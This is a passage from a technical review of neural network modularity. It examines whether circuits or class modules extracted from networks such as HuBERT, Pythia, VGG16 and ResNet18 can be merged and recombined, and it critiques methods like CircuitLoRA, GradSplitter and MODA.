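The unmerged score is also about what two separate decisions would produce. The separate vowel circuits were right 82.3% of the time. *CircuitTree* gives no accuracy for consonants, but the single consonant circuit that Wei and colleagues found in HuBERT scored 79.4%. If errors on vowels and consonants are independent, both answers should be right about 0.823 × 0.794, or 65%, of the time. This estimate ignores errors about the order and uses a different consonant circuit, so the close match is partly luck. Still, nothing in the result suggests that the vowel and consonant circuits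 help each other.

The vowel and consonant circuits have little opportunity to interact because they are in separate trees. Even within a tree, each phoneme has its own threshold and its own combination of shared and private masks, so the system has to run HuBERT separately for each distinct combination and compare the outputs afterwards. Merging lets phonemes share masks inside the network, but the system chooses between phonemes and assembles the syllable outside it.

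The merging also depends on labelled recordings. The researchers did not train or tune the system on whole syllables, so the transcription is zero-shot in that respect. But they used labels to find each circuit, set its threshold and decide which masks to share. They do not specify which recordings they used to choose the shared masks. The CLIP unions needed no such tuning once the class circuits had been found.

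To compose phonemes inside the network, one would merge a vowel circuit and a consonant circuit into a single network, run it once, and read both phonemes from its output. If this worked, it would establish coexistence, one of the three claims that a working union could support. Showing interaction would also require a task that needs something neither circuit supplies, such as recognising a vowel that sounds different because of the consonant next to it.

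### Arithmetic in two steps

Two-step arithmetic comes closer to a task that needs both circuits, because the second step uses the result of the first. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a combined task made up of problems such as (61 − 45) × 45. The researchers found one circuit for addition and subtraction and another for multiplication and division, then compared the union of the two with a circuit found directly for the combined task. They used EAP-IG to find the circuits, and their main model was Pythia-1.4B.

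They ranked the edges in each circuit by importance and counted how many of the top edges were the same.

| Circuits compared | Top 100 | Top 500 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union and combined task | 69 | 259 | 470 |
| Addition/subtraction and multiplication/division | 51 | 187 | 357 |
| Addition/subtraction and number sequences | 42 | 156 | 286 |

Wang, Hu and colleagues conclude that the union approximates the circuit for the combined task. The approximation is rough, because fewer than half of the top 1,000 edges are the same. Even two circuits for different kinds of arithmetic share more than a third. The comparison also lacks an important control, the overlap between each separate circuit and the circuit for the combined task. If the multiplication circuit alone shared 65 of its top 100 edges with the combined-task circuit, including the subtraction circuit would have added very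 little.

Their two examples of the combined task give a specific reason to suspect this. In both, the clean and corrupted problems differ only in the last number, as in (43 − 7) × 21 and (43 − 7) × 88. Pythia reads from left to right, so everything it computes before the last number is identical in the two runs. EAP-IG multiplies the difference between the two signals by a gradient, so those computations score zero. If the other problems follow the same pattern, an edge that is only active while the model reads 43 − 7 cannot enter the circuit for the combined task, even if it is essential to the calculation. The search would therefore favour edges involved in the second step, and its result would be a poor standard for judging whether the union covers both steps.

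The researchers also used the union to guide fine-tuning. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, fine-tunes a model with little compute by keeping its weights fixed and training a small correction to each layer. A correction's rank determines how many trainable numbers it has. Their variant, CircuitLoRA, compares circuits from before and after fine-tuning to find the five layers whose edges change most. It gives these layers corrections of rank 32 instead of 8. The table shows accuracy on the combined task.

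| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9% |
| LoRA, rank 32 in every layer | 64.7% |
| CircuitLoRA, five random layers | 62.3% |
| CircuitLoRA, layers chosen with the union | 65.5% |
| CircuitLoRA, layers chosen with the combined-task circuit | 67.2% |

Choosing layers with the union gained 3.2 points over choosing them at random. It also slightly beat ordinary LoRA of rank 32, which trains more than twice as many parameters. This could be useful because one could reuse circuits from simpler tasks instead of searching for a new one. Each figure is probably an average over five runs, as in the other experiments, but without the spread between runs it is hard to tell whether a difference of one or two points is reliable.

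None of this is a zero-shot result, because the model gained the ability by training on two-step problems. Before that training, it solved fewer than one problem in a hundred. The union served only to select five of the 24 layers. Wang, Hu and colleagues do not report running the union alone on the combined task, and it would probably have failed, because the model that supplied its weights could not do the task either. Their experiment leaves open whether merging a circuit for subtraction with one for multiplication gives a network that can do both in sequence. Testing this would require running the union on two-step problems, without changing any weights, in a model that had learned only the single operations.

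## Class modules cut out of a classifier and reassembled

Since 2020, software engineers have been cutting image classifiers into one part per class and building new classifiers from the parts. They want to drop, add or repair a single class without retraining the whole network, much as a programmer replaces one module of a program. Each part, called a class module, decides whether an image belongs to its class. It usually has its own output, unlike a class circuit in CLIP, and runs without the rest of the network. With a CLIP circuit, the rest of the network stays in place and carries signals from a photograph with no object in it.

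Sun and Guyon (2023), in *Modularity in Deep Learning*, list several properties that people call modularity, including autonomy, specialisation, reusability, combinability and replaceability. The engineers mostly test the last three, while the claim about CLIP concerns the first two. A classifier's parts can be combinable and replaceable without being autonomous or specialised. Suppose we make ten full copies of a ten-class network and read only one class score from each, using a different class each time. If we run all ten copies on each image and choose the class with the highest score, we get exactly the original accuracy. We can also drop any copy, even though all ten "modules" are the same network. The accuracy of a reassembled classifier is therefore weak evidence of separability unless its modules are small and different from one another.

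### Removing the units a class never uses

In 2020, Rangeet Pan and Hridesh Rajan decomposed networks made of dense layers, in which each unit has its own weight for every unit in the layer before. Pan and Rajan (2021), in *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, extended the method to convolutional networks. These apply the same weights at every position in the image, so deleting a weight would affect all positions. For each class, they instead list the positions in each layer whose output should be zero. They build a module in four steps:

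1. Run training images of the class and remove every unit that is inactive for all of them.
2. Run about as many images of other classes and restore some of the units that these need.
3. Replace the outputs for all the other classes with a single output for "other", using the average of their weights.
4. Remove units that mainly support "other".

The second step is necessary because, after the first, the module assigns every image to the module's class. The search for class circuits in CLIP has no equivalent step.

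Pan and Rajan do not train any weights. They classify an image by running the modules separately and combining their outputs by voting. Over nine combinations of network and dataset, reassembling all the modules lowered accuracy by 1.77 percentage points on average. One network's accuracy fell only from 87.1% to 87.0% on CIFAR-10, while another's fell from 85.3% to 78.6%. But the modules were large. On average, each kept roughly 63% of the full network, measured by Jaccard similarity.

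Pan and Rajan also built two-class classifiers from pairs of CIFAR-10 modules. Over six pairs, these averaged 96.4% accuracy, compared with 89.8% for networks trained from scratch on the same two classes. The modules' accuracy may simply come from the original ten-class network they were taken from, so a better comparison would be that network with only the same two labels to choose from.

Modules from different networks combined less well. When Pan and Rajan paired a CIFAR-10 class with a CIFAR-100 class, the classifiers averaged 84.7% accuracy over 16 pairs, compared with 97.4% for networks trained from scratch. Adjusting each module with images of the other class raised the average to 89.8%. Pan and Rajan suspect that each module had learned to reject only the other classes in its own dataset.

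### Learned masks and added outputs

Kingetsu, Kobayashi and Suzuki (2021), in *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition*, train a mask for each class that selects which of the network's weights to keep. They give each weight an adjustable number and keep the weights with the highest numbers, for example the top 10%, while the weights stay fixed. They also train a small added layer for each class, the grafting layer, which turns the network's class scores into a decision about that class. They can then combine the modules without further training.

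The combined classifier stores the union of the masks but applies them one at a time and chooses the class of the most confident module. The masks therefore cannot interfere with one another the way the merged phoneme circuits did.

Kingetsu and colleagues reassembled four small dense networks from modules that kept 10% of the weights. The reassembled networks reached 95.9–96.8% accuracy on handwritten digits and 84.6–86.4% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They report higher accuracy than Pan and Rajan's 2020 method in most cases, but their table shows mixed results on digits and lower accuracy for all four networks on clothing. The table omits the accuracy of the uncut networks, so it doesn't show how much the cutting reduced accuracy.

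They also added a penalty that pulls the masks for different classes towards their average, which keeps the union small. In one network for digits, two masks of 10% each covered 17.5% of the weights without the penalty and 12.2% with it, which gives Jaccard similarities of about 0.14 and 0.64. The network and the digits were the same, so the difference came entirely from the search. Chen, Jin and colleagues' penalty against overlap had the opposite effect in GPT-2. The overlap between two classes can therefore depend heavily on the search objective. A weak version of the penalty towards the average left the accuracy of digit modules almost unchanged, but a strong one could reduce accuracy on colour photographs.

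To check that each module recognises only its own class, Kingetsu and colleagues tested it on the other digits. The module for 0 scored about 44% on a set containing equal numbers of 1s and other digits. They take this as evidence that each module can recognise only one class, but a perfect detector of 0s would score the same. It would reject all the 1s, which counts as wrong, and correctly reject the eight ninths of the other digits that aren't 0s, for a total of 4/9, or 44.4%. The module's single output explains this result, so the masked network behind that output could still contain a general digit recogniser.

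*Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2023) presents GradSplitter, which learns a mask over convolution kernels, the small filters that a convolutional network slides across an image. Each module also has a small trained output network, called a head. Qi and colleagues explain that without a head, a masked network for one class could assign every image to that class. Pan and Rajan's second step addresses the same problem.

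Kingetsu and colleagues train each module on its own yes-or-no decision. Qi and colleagues instead run all the modules on each training image, choose the highest score, and adjust every mask and head to improve that choice. A penalty on the number of kernels keeps the modules small. Across four networks, average accuracy fell from 92.66% to 92.09%, and each module kept 36.88% of the kernels. Their earlier method, CNNSplitter, used a genetic algorithm to search for modules, but its modules were larger and reached only 89.77% accuracy.

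Running one GradSplitter module takes about 47% of the full network's calculations, so running ten modules separately takes nearly five times as many calculations as running the full network.

Given several trained networks, GradSplitter tests all the modules for a class and picks the one with the highest F1 score. Qi and colleagues report that classifiers assembled this way were on average 5.18 points more accurate than the best single network. For new tasks, they came within 2.46 points of networks trained from scratch. Much of the improvement could come from choosing the best network for each class, which works even if each module contains most of its original network.

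### Scores on different scales

Picking the best module for each class doesn't guarantee that the modules work well together. For example, a fish module from one network might accept images that score above 4, while a church module from another might require a score above 11.

| Photograph | Fish module's score | Church module's score | Class with the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 6 | 9 | Church |
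| Church | 2 | 14 | Church |

The fish module correctly accepts the photograph of the fish and rejects the photograph of the church, and the church module does the reverse. But if we choose the class with the higher score, we classify the fish as a church, because the church module gives higher scores to everything.

Training the modules separately does not prevent this. If a module accepts an image when its score $s$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$, it makes the same decisions with the score $cs + d$ and the threshold $c\theta + d$, for any positive $c$, so its accuracy does not determine the scale of its scores. Subtracting each module's threshold from its score would solve the problem in this example, giving 2 against −2 for the fish and −2 against 3 for the church.

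Turning the scores into probabilities doesn't always make them comparable either. Suppose an image is three times as likely to have certain features if it shows the module's class. A module trained on equal numbers of positive and negative images should give it a probability of 75%. If only one training image in ten belonged to the class, the odds would be 3 to 9, and the probability 25%. Both modules would be well calibrated for their own training data.

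CLIP unions avoid this problem because all their scores come from the same untouched readout. GradSplitter avoids it within one network by training the modules together. When Qi and colleagues replace one class of a weak network with a module from a stronger one, they rescale the module's score $o$ to

$$\frac{o - o_{\min}}{o_{\max} - o_{\min}},$$

where $o_{\min}$ and $o_{\max}$ are its lowest and highest scores on training images of its own class. They convert the weak network's scores to values between 0 and 1 separately. The rescaling depends on just two extreme images, and never uses the module's scores on other classes, which are the ones that cause trouble in the example.

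Ngo, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*, instead freeze the weak network and the new module, then train a small dense layer for a few passes through the weak network's training data to adjust all the scores together. They compared this with the rescaling method using the same modules. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the replaced class rose by an average of 12.0 points with the trained layer and 0.6 with rescaling, across 20 replacements. On SVHN, photographs of house numbers, it rose by 3.0 points with the trained layer and fell by 1.1 with rescaling.

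Calibration therefore seems to matter a lot, but the layer may also do more than calibrate. It is trained on labelled images of every class, and in undertrained CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy also rose by 6.8 points on the classes that were not replaced. Training the same layer on the weak network without the new module would show how much of the gain comes from this extra training.

Calibration also can't fix every mismatch. If a fish module was never trained to reject dolphins, it may score some dolphins higher than some fish, and no increasing rescaling of its scores can change that order. This may be why Pan and Rajan's adjusted modules still fell 7.6 points short of networks trained from scratch.

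### Training a network to come apart

Later methods build modularity into training. One of them, MwT, trains mask generators alongside the network. The main method of Ngo and colleagues, called MODA, adds no masks. It adds three terms to the usual classification loss $L_{\text{ce}}$:

$$L = L_{\text{ce}} + \alpha L_{\text{aff}} + \beta L_{\text{dis}} + \gamma L_{\text{com}}.$$

The first two added terms use cosine similarity to compare a layer's activations on two images. $L_{\text{aff}}$ falls as images of the same class produce more similar activation patterns. $L_{\text{dis}}$ is the average similarity between the patterns for images of different classes, so reducing it makes those patterns less alike. $L_{\text{com}}$ penalises the total activation, which pushes weak activations to zero.

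The networks use ReLU units, whose outputs are never negative, so the cosine similarity between two activation patterns can be zero only if no unit is active in both. The second term therefore pushes different classes towards using entirely different units.

After training, a class's module consists of the units that are active on at least 90% of that class's training images. To build a new classifier, Ngo and colleagues merge the chosen modules layer by layer, keeping one copy of each shared unit, and run the result in a single pass with no further training. Of the class-module methods described here, this is the most similar to merging class circuits in CLIP, although it merges units instead of edges.

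Like any union of nodes, the merged network also contains connections between modules A and B that neither had alone. MODA's training makes interference from these connections less likely, a safeguard the CLIP unions lack. Unit $j$ contributes $w_{ij} y_j$ to unit $i$ in the next layer, where $w_{ij}$ is the weight and $y_j$ is unit $j$'s activation. If the units found only in B have zero activation on images of class A, they contribute nothing, whatever their weights.

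Ngo and colleagues compared MODA with MwT, GradSplitter and INCITE, which groups units in a trained network by their effects on each class. The table shows results for VGG16, a convolutional network. The accuracies are averages over many classifiers, each for a different subset of the classes, so they are higher than the accuracy on all classes at once. The last two columns are percentages of the full network's weights.

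| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Average module, CIFAR-10 | Shared by two modules, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network, ordinary training | 95.2% | 78.2% | – | – |
| MODA | 94.5% | 78.2% | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| GradSplitter | 94.7% | 47.3% | 58.7% | 55.3% |
| INCITE | 73.8% | 39% | 52.0% | 51.0% |
| MwT, no retraining | 47.9% | 6.8% | 52.2% | 50.5% |

MwT is designed for users to retrain each new classifier, so it can perform better in practice than in these results. GradSplitter slightly outperformed MODA on CIFAR-10, but its modules contained more than half the network. Only MODA combined small modules with high accuracy on both datasets.

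The overlap in the last column is small partly because it is measured as a share of the whole network, and MODA's modules are themselves small. If two modules each have 2.7% of the weights and share 1.4%, about half of each module is common to both. Their Jaccard similarity is about 0.35, compared with about 0.01 for two random sets of that size. Nearly all the sharing seems to occur in the early layers. Two modules shared over 99% of the weights in the first three convolutional layers, but less than 0.15% in the last three.

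Training for separability did not always produce distinct modules. In ResNet18, the average module contained 98.2% of the network on a random set of 100 ImageNet classes and 99.1% on a set of 100 dog breeds. Merged classifiers matched ordinary training to within a point, but because each module was nearly the whole network, this is close to the case of ten identical copies. VGG16's modules were much smaller, at 8.8% and 7.9% of the network, but two modules typically shared around 90% of their weights. Most of VGG16's weights are in its dense layers, so a module could keep a large part of the convolutional layers and still contain only a small share of the total weights.

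Adding the penalty on total activation to the other two terms made modules 17.8% smaller on average and reduced the accuracy of merged classifiers by 0.2 points. In ResNet18 on ImageNet, the penalty reduced module size by less than 0.5%. Full networks trained with all three terms averaged 83.7% accuracy, compared with 83.9% for ordinary training, but took a third longer to train.

Ngo and colleagues note that their 90% rule applies to any network, but they report no results from using it on ordinarily trained ones. Without this control, it is unclear how much of the modules' small size comes from the new training and how much from the rule. Comparisons with the other methods in the table can't settle this, because those methods cut networks differently.

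### Two routes to a(a + b)

Merged class modules only have to work in the same network, without using each other's outputs. Shi and colleagues also tested whether separate parts can supply inputs to one another. They reconstructed $a(a+b)$ by connecting subnetworks for single operations from their arithmetic network in two ways.

In the first route, the addition subnetwork calculates $a+b$. Its outputs are rounded to zeros and ones and passed, together with the original $a$, to the multiplication subnetwork. In the second route, one subnetwork calculates $a^2$ and another calculates $ab$, and both results are rounded and passed to the addition subnetwork. With $a=5$ and $b=3$, the first route calculates $5 \times 8 = 40$, and the second calculates $25 + 15 = 40$.

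Both routes worked without retraining, and the first was slightly more accurate. With the two strongest sparsity penalties shown, both were at least as accurate as the full network calculating $a(a+b)$ directly. This is better evidence of reuse than a union that can still classify two classes, because each subnetwork has to handle another's output.

The sparsity penalty mainly made the subnetworks smaller and more specialised. Without it, each subnetwork did not fully preserve its own operation and kept close to a quarter of the weights, largely because the selection rule takes the top quarter. A weak penalty made the subnetworks considerably more accurate at about the same size, and a stronger one also made them much smaller. In the deepest hidden layer, the weak penalty raised the specialisation score to 0.48 and the stronger one raised it further, but doubling the stronger penalty did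 not raise it any more.

But recombination also worked without any penalty, so it does not require a sparse network. Shi and colleagues show that as the penalty increases, so does the ratio of accuracy to the share of weights kept. This ratio would increase even if accuracy stayed the same, because the subnetworks shrink.

Someone could also calculate $a(a+b)$ by running the full network twice, first on $a$ and $b$ to read the output for the sum, then on $a$ and that sum to read the output for the product. The recombination therefore shows that the extracted parts still work, but it doesn't show that the network itself combines them this way. The researchers choose the order, pass the results between runs, and round them, which removes small errors before they build up.

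The same steps could provide a simple test of a new ability. Passing $b$ instead of $a$ to the multiplication subnetwork would produce $b(a+b)$. Shi and colleagues define this function as a sixth rule but do not train their standard network on it.

### From modular networks to ordinary ones

MODA's results suggest that, at least on small images, a network can keep its classes fairly separate in later layers and still be about as accurate as an ordinary one, so good performance does not always require entanglement. ResNet18's classes did not separate on ImageNet, so this may not hold for harder tasks, or the penalties may need adjusting for them.

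Neither MODA nor Shi and colleagues' sparse arithmetic network shows that ordinary training produces separable parts. In MODA, different classes use different units, and merging works, because the loss rewards this separation. CLIP's training had no such loss. The arithmetic network likewise became strongly specialised only under its sparsity penalty.

The large size of modules cut from ordinary networks also doesn't prove that those networks are entangled. GradSplitter's modules contain more than half of VGG16, but Vi-CD found class circuits with under 10% of the edges in an ordinary vision transformer. The two methods count different elements and treat the rest of the network differently, so part of the gap could come from the cutting method.

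Modular networks could still serve as a positive control for interpreting unions in ordinary ones. Researchers could train two copies of the same network, one normally and one with MODA's extra terms, then find and merge class circuits in both with the same method. Before comparing the unions, they would need to confirm that removing one class's exclusive parts from the modular copy harms that class and spares the others. If unions scored equally well in both copies, but the same removal damaged several classes in the ordinary one, a high union score would not indicate separability.

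The two copies should be vision transformers to make the comparison close to CLIP, but Ngo and colleagues have tested MODA only on convolutional networks. Many transformers use activation functions whose outputs can be slightly negative. Positive and negative terms in the cosine similarity can then cancel, so two classes could have a similarity of zero while using all the same units. The loss would need a different measure of overlap to reliably make classes in such a transformer use different units.
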